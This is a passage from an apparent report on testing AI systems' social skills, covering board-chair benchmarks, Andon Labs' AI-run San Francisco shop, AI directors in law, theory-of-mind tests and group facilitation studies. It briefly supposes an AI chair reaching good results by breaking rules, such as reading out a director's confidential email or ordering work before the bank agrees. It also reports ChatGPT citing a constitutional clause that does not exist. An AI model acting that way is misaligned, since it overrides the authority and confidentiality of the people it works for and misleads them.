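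How the benchmarks treat each feature matters more for a board than how many include it. All 27 that include authority deal with formal authority, such as a written policy or a manager's approval. None covers the kind the retired founder has, which rests on what people know and whom they listen to. Of the 66 that include the distribution of information, only four have colleagues hold any of the information. The 44 that include incentives seldom require the AI to do anything about them, since only seven of the papers describe a task in which it must negotiate or align people's interests.

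Barres and Barton work at Mercor, which supplies AI companies with expert-made training data and tests, so Mercor would profit if developers decided they needed a new kind of benchmark. The counting relied on a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which read each benchmark's paper and had to support every positive answer with a quotation. It would have missed any feature of a benchmark that the paper did not describe.

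Barres and colleagues also report evidence that weakens the complaint. In a separate sample of 523 conference benchmarks that looked organisational or were based on games, 77% claimed at least one of the six features. Such tests exist, but AI companies and the main indices pay less attention to them, although this is changing. Only one of the 49 prominent benchmarks from before 2023 claimed any of the features, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026.

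Their most useful suggestion for a test designer is to keep the technical task the same and vary the organisation around it. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench (Barres et al.) already does this. Success fell substantially when the AI had to guide a customer through the steps instead of carrying them out itself.

A designer could do the same with the old factory. In the easiest version, all the facts are in the board papers. In the next, they are spread among the directors, and in the hardest, one director has a reason to hide what he knows. Suppose boards chaired by the AI reach the right decision in 95%, 85% and 50% of meetings, and boards chaired by humans in 80%, 75% and 65%. The AI has the higher average, at 77% to 73%, but it does worse than the human chairs in the hardest version. A company that compared only the averages would appoint the AI without knowing about this weakness.

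Barres and colleagues also separate the result from the conduct that produced it. An AI chair could reach the right answer by breaking the organisation's rules, for example by reading out a director's confidential email or telling the managers to begin before the bank has agreed. A test's rules of conduct should therefore cover confidentiality and authority as well as honesty.

### Four months in charge of a shop

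In Vending-Bench 2, another benchmark in the survey, an AI runs a simulated vending business. The simulation includes adversarial suppliers and failed deliveries but no colleagues, managers or approvals. In 2026 Andon Labs, the company that made the benchmark, gave an AI a real shop with human staff.

SFist (2026) reported in April that Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and told an AI agent to open a shop there for less than $100,000 and make a profit. The agent, Luna, was built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. One founder, Axel Backlund, told ABC News that they wanted to see how AI models behave in situations that will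 become common (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*).

The shop had probably lost about $38,000, rather than the $62,000 that Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, reports for its first four months. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, which draws on a report in *Der Spiegel* and on figures that Andon Labs publishes, says that just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 was left, so somebody seems to have mistaken the balance for the loss. A reporter from SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found $60,000 left in September, which fits the smaller loss.

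The shop was still doing badly. It had sold 800 products, roughly seven a day, for about $25,000. Luna's computing had cost about $26,000, which was more than the shop's sales even before stock and wages. At that rate the computing would cost $78,000 a year, so Luna was not obviously cheaper than a human manager.

Some of the losses may not be Luna's fault. New shops often lose money in their first months, and the founders didn't expect this one to be lucrative. There are no similar shops run by human managers to compare it with, so nobody can say how much better a person would have done with the same $100,000.

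Luna's dealings with people are more informative for testing a chair. It would have had customers phone it for every price, but the staff overruled it and put up price labels. After four months it still didn't have permission for the awning and the shop sign. Felix Carson, one of the staff, thought a human would have got it long before. Getting a permit takes little expertise, but someone has to find the right official and chase them, as a chair has to chase a finance director who hasn't released the money.

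Luna also had an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna issued repeated warnings before recommending dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

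It is harder to establish who was running the shop. Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website, that it had approved orders, artist deals and rota changes without human approval, and had referred a broken checkout tool to its human board. The SFGate reporter thought that people had to rubber-stamp its decisions. Carson called Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but he also told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended.

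Carson's good sense presumably saved the shop from some of Luna's mistakes, much as clinicians backed up the chatbots in the therapy trials. As in those trials, an evaluator should record every intervention, including the times when somebody ignores the AI without saying so. Otherwise, an AI could pass because a company secretary rewrites its muddled minutes each month.

One shop, like one AI board, is only a single case. A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona has done no better than Luna. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI's computing costs at least as much as the café takes in. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents, partly to make many more such experiments possible.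 Newer agents may do better, since Andon Labs opened its shop with a model that is now well behind the best.

### Whether an AI can legally take the chair

An AI good enough to run a board meeting might still be unable to serve as a director, because company law in many places restricts directorships to people. Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, and Australia allows only individuals aged 18 or over.

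*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ as saying that "a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law". If a board approves an illegal payment, a court can fine the directors or ban them from running companies, but neither penalty would have much effect on software. McEnteggart also said that no one can vouch that a bot is fit and proper to sit on a board.

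Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI called SKAI to its board in October 2025 and gave it a vote. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. It would be interesting to know whether its vote has ever changed a result. A headhunter told Birchall that he knew of other boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but that this was very uncommon.

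More often, human directors use AI to help with their own work. Australian courts considered this in 2026, in cases that Neely (2026) summarises in *AI in the boardroom*. One of them, *ASIC v Bekier*, concerned the directors of Star Entertainment, a casino company. The Federal Court accepted that directors commonly use AI to get through their board papers and objected not to this in itself but to private reliance on computer-made summaries "unregulated by any agreed policy". It said that technology may help directors understand the papers but cannot displace their judgement.

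In the other case, *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, directors relied on a chatbot for more than a summary. Instead of taking legal advice, two of a company's three director-shareholders asked ChatGPT how to get rid of the third. ChatGPT treated him as an underperforming employee and cited a clause of the company's constitution that did not exist. The judge remarked that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" and found that the two directors had treated him oppressively.

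Neely warns that this is thin evidence, since one case was about a casino's board and the other was a dispute between three shareholders. Neither court had to decide whether an AI could be a director. But *Bekier* is relevant to testing an AI chair in a real Australian company, because the directors would still have to exercise their own judgement. They could easily stop doing so if the AI summarised the papers, the discussion and the decision for them.

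A test designer can avoid most of the legal obstacles. An invented company needs no lawful directors, so an AI can chair its meetings in an exercise without anybody's permission. In a real company, a human director could hold the office of chair and follow the AI's directions on when to open each item and whom to call to speak. The human would have the recognised right to close a discussion or put a motion to the vote. The human would also have to refuse any improper instruction, and evaluators would count each refusal against the AI.

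Each director could also write down a view, with reasons, before the AI sums up, to protect the directors' judgement. Neely thinks the minutes should let a stranger distinguish the AI's analysis from the directors' reasoning. If the directors' notes were attached to the minutes, an evaluator could also see whether the AI had summed up their views or replaced them with something tidier.

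## Testing whether an AI can handle social dynamics in a group

Social dynamics are the ways members of a group affect one another: who has influence, who the others leave out, what people imply, and how quarrels start and end. Unlike a board, most groups have no agenda, minutes or chair. A test designer has to turn each of these dynamics into something an observer can record.

In an invented example, five students share a house and a group chat. Priya has not spoken to Tom since he threw a party the night before her exam. An observer can measure influence by whose suggestions the others adopt. If nobody replies when Lena proposes a cleaning rota, but everybody agrees when Tom proposes the same rota two days later, Tom has more influence than Lena. To find out whom the group leaves out, the observer can count each person's unanswered messages and note who hears about plans last.

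The chat doesn't show everything people mean, so the observer has to ask them. When Priya writes "Don't worry, I'll do the washing-up again", the observer can ask her privately what she meant, ask the AI the same question and compare the answers. If two people who used to answer each other stop, they may have quarrelled. The quarrel is probably over when they can arrange something without a third person carrying messages. Message counts alone can mislead, because a housemate who never writes in the chat may be lonely or may just prefer talking in the kitchen. The observer should also ask every member from time to time how things are.

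An AI could do well in this house by answering questions about the housemates correctly, saying the right things to them, or leaving the household better off. The third is what matters, but researchers have mostly tested the first, probably because it is the easiest to test.

### Answering questions about a social scene

Many theory-of-mind tests for AI come from tests that psychologists use with children. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief says the basket. A language model reads the story as text and chooses from a list of answers, and its score is the percentage it gets right. Kosinski reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests of this kind without being trained to, according to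 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By 2025, GPT-5 had full marks on the theory-of-mind questions in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

Such a score can overstate what a model could do in the house, partly because knowing what people believe is different from predicting what they will do. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests the two separately, with three questions about each story. For the story of Mary and the can of mouldy crisps, the questions would be whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable.

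Saxena, Janzen and Maaß gave these questions to three open models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have predicted their actions better. The model's overall score of 51.5% obscured this gap.

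When the researchers reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its prediction accuracy rose to 63.2%. It had apparently been failing to use knowledge it already had. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform, but Saxena and colleagues' advice to report the two kinds of question separately applies to any model.

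Another reason for doubt is that a model has probably met many versions of Sally and Anne in its training data. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, therefore replaced the story with a game. Two language models each get a profession and the same list of four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a gardener and the words are "oven", "spade", "basil" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

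- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "basil", which suits them both.
- If only the chef knows the other's profession, both should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking.
- If neither knows, both should choose "time", the common word that has nothing to do with either job.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. In the third it struggled unless it was instructed to think about what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only about 20% to 30% of games in the second condition. In the third, players who went wrong usually picked the word that suited their own profession, as if their partner must know it too. A housemate makes the same mistake when he assumes everybody knows why Priya is angry. All the players were language models, so the results don't show how well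 Gemini would coordinate with a person.

### Acting well in a conversation

A model may be able to describe the right behavior and still not follow it. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If they play repeatedly, the fair solution is to take turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 could state this solution when asked but did not take turns when it played.

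An AI might also calm Tom down without understanding him. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) argues that people can plan how to persuade someone by working out what that person knows and wants, but that language models persuade without planning this way.

Training a model for theory-of-mind tests doesn't reliably make it better to talk to. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took four techniques that raised the test scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B and tried them in simulated conversations. None significantly improved the models' help with practical tasks such as mathematics and editing. In emotional support, GPT-4o's ratings rose slightly, but some of the training lowered Llama's safety and ethics ratings. When 100 people chatted with versions of the models and ranked their replies,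 the gains were often too small for them to notice.

The standard way to test conversation is role-play. SOTOPIA, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, places two language models in a scenario and gives each a character and a social goal. The characters interact through speech, gestures and actions, and another model, GPT-4, can then score them on seven dimensions, including whether a character achieved its goal and whether it behaved believably (*LIFELONG SOTOPIA*, 2025). SOTOPIA has 450 tasks, including 70 hard ones with more complex conflicts between goals (*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, 2026).

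In a SOTOPIA-style version of the student house, Tom's goal might be to hold another party on Friday and Priya's to have a quiet week. The model playing Tom could achieve his goal by wearing Priya down, so a designer should not rely on the goal score alone. The choice of partner also matters. The main experiments in the 2026 paper used GPT-4o as the other character, and a model that has learnt to get its way with GPT-4o may have learnt little about dealing with a housemate like Priya.

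A single scene also leaves out the history between people, which is most of what makes a shared house difficult. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* links many scenes so that characters have to remember earlier ones. Models with a simple memory got worse at achieving their goals as the scenes went on, while people stayed good at it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have better memory, but a test of a single conversation would not have found the problem in either the older or the newer models.

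In a group conversation, an AI also has to decide whether to speak. *When2Speak* (2026) tests this by stopping a group conversation at each turn and having the model choose between speaking and silence. After training on such conversations, four open models hardly ever spoke when they should have stayed silent, but they missed between 74% and 79% of the turns on which they should have spoken. An AI that stays silent this often misses chances to help the group, such as by suggesting that someone apologise, even if its silence offends nobody.

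*MultiTalk* (2026) comes closer to a real group. It puts the model into a recorded meeting as one of the named participants and scores six group skills, including answering different people appropriately, combining what several speakers have said and handling disagreement. It inserts the model's replies into the transcript of what the people actually said, so nobody in the meeting reacts to them, even if the model insults a colleague.

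The right reply is also hard to determine. An AI's reply can be compared with what the human said next, but *MPCEval* (2026) warns that this is not the only valid message. In one of its examples, people are solving a logic puzzle in a group chat, and the next human message is "@all where you gone". A reply about the puzzle might have been more useful.

People also find some of this hard, so a test designer should give people the same task before setting a standard for AI. In the meetings studied in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026), human judges tended to be worse at predicting the next speaker when more people shared the talking.

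### Making a group do better

Two experiments have put an AI into groups of people and measured what the groups achieved. Both used hidden profiles, the puzzles suggested earlier for testing a board chair, in which members have to pool what each privately knows.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, which was either a sixth person or GPT-4o posting every 90 seconds. GPT-4o led groups to share more information, mainly by getting the least active members to contribute more. Neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators significantly improved the final decisions.

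The human facilitators were members of the public with no special training, which makes them a suitable comparison for a shared house, but a professional might have done better. Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, had a better result. It asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. It intervened only if the highest rating was above 70, and it was not told which candidate was best. Of the 46 groups without GPT-5, 15 (33%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) when it addressed the whole group and 26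 of 46 when it messaged each member privately.

That is a large improvement, but some of it may have come from getting people to agree rather than from better reasoning. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Groups without the AI mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 for groups with private messages and 2.3 for groups with public messages. Only the increase with public messages was significant. In a house, agreement would be welcome if the housemates had understood one another, but less so if Lena had merely given in.

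Córdova and colleagues did not test human facilitators, so they cannot say whether GPT-5 did as well as a person would. The two experiments also used different models, message timing, group sizes and puzzles, any of which could explain why only one found better decisions.

### Measuring one member's contribution

To compare an AI with a human member, a designer has to put each of them in the same seat and work out how much of the group's success is due to whoever is sitting there. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, developed a method for doing this with people:

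1. Test everyone alone on the skills that the group task needs.
2. Assign each person at random to several different groups.
3. Predict each group's score from its members' individual scores.
4. Subtract the prediction from the score the group actually got.
5. Average what is left over across all of a person's groups.

One group may do better than predicted because of any of its members, or by luck. If six groups in a row do better than predicted and Maya is the only person they have in common, she is probably the reason. People must be assigned to groups at random, because otherwise popular people could join the strongest groups and get credit for their results.

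Weidmann and Deming found that some people consistently make their groups do better than predicted. These "team players" score higher on a test of social intelligence, but they don't differ from others in IQ, personality, education or gender. Weidmann and Deming estimated social skill from both that test and the difference between groups' actual and predicted performance, and found that it improved a group's performance about as much as IQ did. They also found some evidence that team players get their teammates to try harder.

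*What Drives Team Success?* (2025) found a similar effect in a large dataset from a team-based game. People who were good team players tended to stay that way when they changed roles, and they mattered more in larger teams. Measuring the effect reliably required a minimum number of observations of each person.

An invented example shows how the method would work for an AI. Maya and the AI each join four groups, and each time they have three human companions. Working alone on similar puzzles, the AI scores 90 out of 100 and Maya scores 50. Results from hundreds of all-human groups show that the best prediction is

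predicted score = 10 + 0.8 × (average individual score of the four members)

In the first row of the table, the three companions average 50, so with the AI the group averages 60 and its predicted score is 58. The group scores 52, 6 points below the prediction.

| Companions' average | Predicted with AI | Actual with AI | Left over | Predicted with Maya | Actual with Maya | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
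| 50 | 58 | 52 | −6 | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| 60 | 64 | 59 | −5 | 56 | 60 | +4 |
| 70 | 70 | 71 | +1 | 62 | 65 | +3 |
| 80 | 76 | 70 | −6 | 68 | 76 | +8 |
| Average | 67 | 63 | −4 | 59 | 64 | +5 |

Maya's groups scored 64 and the AI's scored 63, although she is far worse at the puzzles. Given the AI's skill, its groups should have scored 8 points higher than hers, but they scored below their predictions and hers scored above. Perhaps the others stopped thinking once the AI had spoken, or perhaps Maya asked the quiet member what he knew. The gap between predicted and actual scores doesn't identify the cause, so the evaluators would have to look for it in the transcripts.

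Four groups are too few to draw a conclusion. If scores typically vary by 10 points around the prediction, the margin of error on each average leftover is about 10 points with four groups and about 2 with 100. The AI can join 100 groups in an afternoon, but Maya would need weeks, so the designer can instead have 50 people join six groups each. This also gives a fairer picture of ordinary human performance than testing Maya alone.

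The prediction formula comes from human groups, so if no human ever scored 90 alone, nobody knows whether it holds for a member who does. The evaluators should also report the groups' average actual scores. Random assignment makes those averages fair to compare without a formula. The puzzles should be ones that nobody, including the AI, can solve alone. Otherwise, an AI could raise its group's score just by posting the answer, without any social skill.

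A group can also score well while one member is unhappy, and a puzzle among strangers is too short to show how the AI would affect people who live together. To test that, a university that assigns students to flats at random could ask for volunteers, then add the AI to the group chats of 100 flats and an ordinary adult to the chats of another 100. Some months later, evaluators would ask every student privately how the flat was getting on. They would compare the two groups on the average answer and on the answer of the least happy member of each flat. With 100 flats in each group, the margin of error would again be about 0.28 standard deviations.

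### People leading teams of AI agents

Assembling so many groups of people is expensive. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested the cheaper method mentioned earlier for screening board chairs, in which people lead AI agents. Each of the 249 leaders led six groups of three human followers and six groups of three GPT-4o agents, and about half led the humans first.

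Each group had to solve a puzzle, such as why a machine had broken down, using clues divided among its members. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them and then state how likely each of five answers was. The score was higher when these probabilities were closer to the correct ones.

Leadership made a large difference. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. Leaders who did well with AI agents also tended to do well with people, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this correlation reflects skills that help with any followers, such as fast typing and logical reasoning. After the researchers allowed for these skills, the correlation was 0.69.

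Both figures include a correction for measurement error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

The corrected figure estimates how closely the two abilities would correlate if researchers could measure both perfectly. The observed correlations were 0.67 and 0.52. An employer who picks leaders with the AI test has to work with the observed figures, and a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about 27% of the variation between leaders (0.52²).

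Whether their followers were human or AI, good leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth conversation and said "we" more often. But expressing positive feelings was clearly associated with success only when the followers were human. This could matter a great deal in a house where two people aren't speaking, because the difficulty there is mostly emotional. The puzzles also didn't involve any grudges between group members.

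The AI version cost $23 per participant and the human version $114. Weidmann and colleagues did not test AI leaders. Using the method to do so would require many different AI systems, because with only ten, an observed correlation of 0.69 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9.

### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

GPT-4o's followers were simulated participants, language models playing people in a test. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how well results with such participants predict results with real people. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent deals with a shop's customers, and kept GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

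The first experiment varied the model that played the customer. GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. A company could therefore raise its agent's score by nearly nine points just by switching the customer model.

Then they had real people play the customer in 18 tasks, chosen so that GPT-4o's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to its 50% average with simulated customers. But the simulated results were much too low for some tasks and much too high for others. On the tasks where GPT-4o had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real ones. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with real ones.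 Luck may explain part of the first difference, since an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes gets right, but it explains the second less convincingly.

Simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. The simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. GPT-4o completed 39.4% of tasks for the former and 50.6% for the latter.

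A simulated person can also make the task easier by accident. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated customers that give away information too early (one volunteers his name at the start), invent facts, or stop before the task is finished. If a simulated Priya had begun by clearly explaining why she was angry, that would have removed the hardest part of the test.

These findings are compatible with the good results of the leadership test. That test only had to rank human leaders roughly correctly, which it can do even if every leader finds AI followers easier to lead than people. Testing whether an AI is human-level means comparing it with humans, and simulated participants might give the AI an advantage, just as a board of AI agents might favor an AI chair. Designers can use simulated participants, preferably played by several different models, to rehearse a test and discard weak systems,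 but the final comparison needs real people.

### What makes people call an AI socially intelligent

Real people can both respond to an AI and judge it, and many already think well of AI's social abilities. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 200 adults in the United States. Of these, 63.5% agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence, and 89% said they had dealt with one that seemed to have it. Participants had read a definition of social intelligence first, which may have influenced their answers, and the sample was too small and selective to represent the country.

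The researchers also asked what made an AI seem socially intelligent, or what would. These were the commonest answers:

| Ability | Share of participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Keeping a conversation going and adapting to it | 36% |
| Communicating like a human | 31.5% |
| Understanding the current situation | 30% |
| Recognising emotions | 29.5% |
| Expressing empathy | 27% |
| Offering help without being asked | 25% |

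Only 12% of respondents mentioned remembering things from one conversation to the next, although an AI that forgot housemates' past quarrels would be little help in settling a new one. Nearly everyone who had met a socially intelligent AI was thinking of a chatbot, and people mostly talk to chatbots alone. That may be why the main answers describe a good conversation partner and none is about bringing two other people together.

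Mathur and colleagues recommend that evaluators distinguish the abilities an AI reliably shows from the social intelligence that people attribute to it. In the student house, an AI could write kindly to Priya and Tom every evening, and both might rate it highly while still avoiding each other. Another AI might annoy Tom by telling him to apologise, but persuade him to do it. An evaluator should record the housemates' opinions of the AI separately from whether Priya and Tom are speaking to each other.

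Two of the 200 participants rejected the idea that an AI could be socially intelligent, because they thought social intelligence required feelings or an inner life. The results of a test in a shared house would probably not change their minds.

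## Why the same statement is received differently from different speakers

People who think a machine has no inner life may also respond differently to its advice. Suppose the furniture maker's board is discussing a new range of garden benches, and somebody says, "I think we should stop this project." If the chair says it, the managers may cancel the timber order immediately. If a new employee says it, somebody will probably assume she has misunderstood the project and explain it again. If the sales director says it, and he wants the project's budget for himself, the others will suspect his motives. If a machine says it, one director may assume it has found something in the figures, while another wonders whether it understands the product.

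At least six facts about the speaker can change how people take the same seven words, and an experimenter could study each fact by changing it and keeping the others the same.

| What differs | What the listener wants to know | What an experimenter could change |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Does she know enough to be right, and is she honest? | Her record on earlier projects |
| Status | How much do the others respect her? | Her job title |
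| Inferred motive | What does she gain if we agree? | Whether she would get the project's budget |
| Shared history | How did she treat us last time? | Whether she backed the listener's last proposal |
| Accountability | What happens to her if she is wrong? | Whether the minutes record her name |
| Perceived effort | How much work went into this? | Whether she spent three weeks on it or ten minutes |

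The effects of a speaker's knowledge, motive and status overlap. The sales director may know more about benches than anyone else in the room, but his motive makes his knowledge less useful to the others. The chair's status may add weight to her opinion on timber, even though she knows nothing about it.

A machine is an odd case on several rows. It has no bonus to protect, though directors may suspect that the company selling it has money at stake. It cannot lose its job as a chair can. It may have read every invoice in four seconds, so a director who judges work by the time it took will underrate it. Time spent is a fair clue when a person did the work and nobody can check it, because three weeks with the accounts usually turns up more than a glance. A director can better judge a machine's work by what it read and what it checked.

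### When disbelief is fair

Treating speakers differently can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose 30% of projects at this stage ought to stop. If a speaker says "stop" about a fraction *a* of the bad projects and a fraction *b* of the sound ones, then the chance that a project is bad, once the speaker has said "stop", is

0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*)

| Speaker | Says "stop" about bad projects | Says "stop" about sound projects | Chance that this project is bad |
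|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| New employee | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| Rival | 90% | 90% | 30% |

The rival's statement leaves the chance at 30%, because he says the same about nearly every project but his own. He may still have a good argument, so if he hands round a letter from a timber supplier who is going bankrupt, the directors should read it.

An evaluator could work out the machine's row by running it on old projects whose outcomes are known. If it turns out to be exactly as reliable as the chair, the directors should put the chance at 77% when it says "stop". If they treat it like the new employee and put the chance at 46%, their estimate is 31 percentage points too low.

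In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) argues that a listener should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is telling the truth. If she gives him less, he suffers what Fricker calls a credibility deficit. A speaker can also get too much credibility. In one of Fricker's examples, patients ask an overworked family doctor questions that need a specialist, and they trust his answers more than he does. Patients could likewise give an AI therapist too much credibility if they assume that it has read everything ever written about depression.

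A credibility deficit may be nobody's fault. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man online, finds him listed under medical sciences and therefore gives little weight to his views on ethical theory. He is in fact an ethicist too, working in a medical department, so her error is innocent. Fricker thinks that even if the search was careless, the error was a stupid mistake rather than an injustice to him.

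Fricker reserves the term testimonial injustice for credibility deficits that come from prejudice. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty because prejudice has affected their judgement.

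Prejudice can also be polite. In the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects Ripley of murdering her fiancé, Dickie. Dickie's father tells her that "there's female intuition, and then there are facts." In the severest cases, which Fricker and Law discuss in a later interview, the speaker's words don't register at all. The lack of replies to Lena's message about the cleaning rota may have been a small example of this, or everyone else in the student house may have been asleep.

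Fricker accepts some use of stereotypes, since listeners have to judge quickly and some generalisations are sound. A director who doubts an AI's arithmetic because he remembers the chatbots of 2023 has a stereotype that used to be accurate. If he changes his mind when he sees the system's record, he was merely out of date, but if he has seen the record and still dismisses every warning as "just autocomplete", he is closer to Dickie's father. Whether or not he has wronged the machine, this is a problem for the test, because his response no longer depends on what the machine said.

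### The same article from a physicist and from *Pravda*

In the classic experiment on this subject, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four current controversies and varied the name printed at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some copies credited it to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

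The researchers presented the survey as the work of a national polling body, and one of them handed out the articles as a guest lecturer, so that students would not connect the survey with the articles. Each topic had one article for and one against, both of which could plausibly have come from either source.

Sixty-one students came to all three sessions and read four articles each, so there were 122 readings with a trusted source and 122 with a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss counted the readings after which a student's opinion moved towards the article and subtracted those after which it moved away. The right-hand column below combines two of their results.

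| Source | Net change straight after reading | Net change four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| Distrusted | 6.6% | 14.0% |

The submarine article shifted a net 36% of students towards its position when it was attributed to Oppenheimer, and a net 0% when it was attributed to *Pravda*. Students understood the distrusted articles but didn't believe them. They learned about as much from them as from the trusted ones, answering 81.5% of quiz questions correctly after reading a distrusted source and 84% after a trusted one.

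Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered much of the content but had stopped rejecting it because they no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suspected that reminding students of the source would bring the gap back, and they had begun an experiment to test this.

The sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive as people forget its distrusted source, would not help an AI chair much, because the board votes the same afternoon. Nor would it necessarily help an AI therapist or housemate. A reader can forget that an article came from *Pravda*, but someone who talks to an AI every evening is reminded of the source each time. If distrust of the AI fades, it will more likely be because the AI has earned some trust.

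Every article in the experiment had a named source, so the results don't show whether Oppenheimer's name helped or *Pravda*'s hurt. The sources also differed in several ways at once, since *Pravda* presumably knew less than Oppenheimer about American submarines and had more reason to mislead. On one topic, the future of cinemas, the less trusted source changed slightly more opinions (a net 16.7% for a film-gossip columnist and 12.9% for *Fortune* magazine), but with about 30 readings each, the difference could easily be chance.

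Much of the students' distrust was probably fair by Fricker's standard, because an American reader in 1951 had good reason to doubt *Pravda* on submarines. It is harder to find a good reason to discount an idea because a woman proposed it.

### Who gets credit and who gets elected

In *The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018), McClean, Martin and colleagues examined what people gain by speaking up at work, separating proposing improvements from pointing out problems. One study followed teams of military cadets. In the other, participants listened to a team meeting in which the speaker was named either Eric or Erica and the script was otherwise the same.

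Men who proposed improvements gained status, and others became more likely to see them as leaders, while women who did the same gained less. Men who pointed out problems didn't get the same benefit.

McClean and colleagues measured how the speaker's standing with the team changed, which may differ from how the team received the idea. A team could adopt Erica's suggestion and still choose Eric to lead it. Over a year of meetings, a speaker's standing and the reception of their ideas would become harder to separate, because someone who gets no credit for a good idea has less influence in later meetings.

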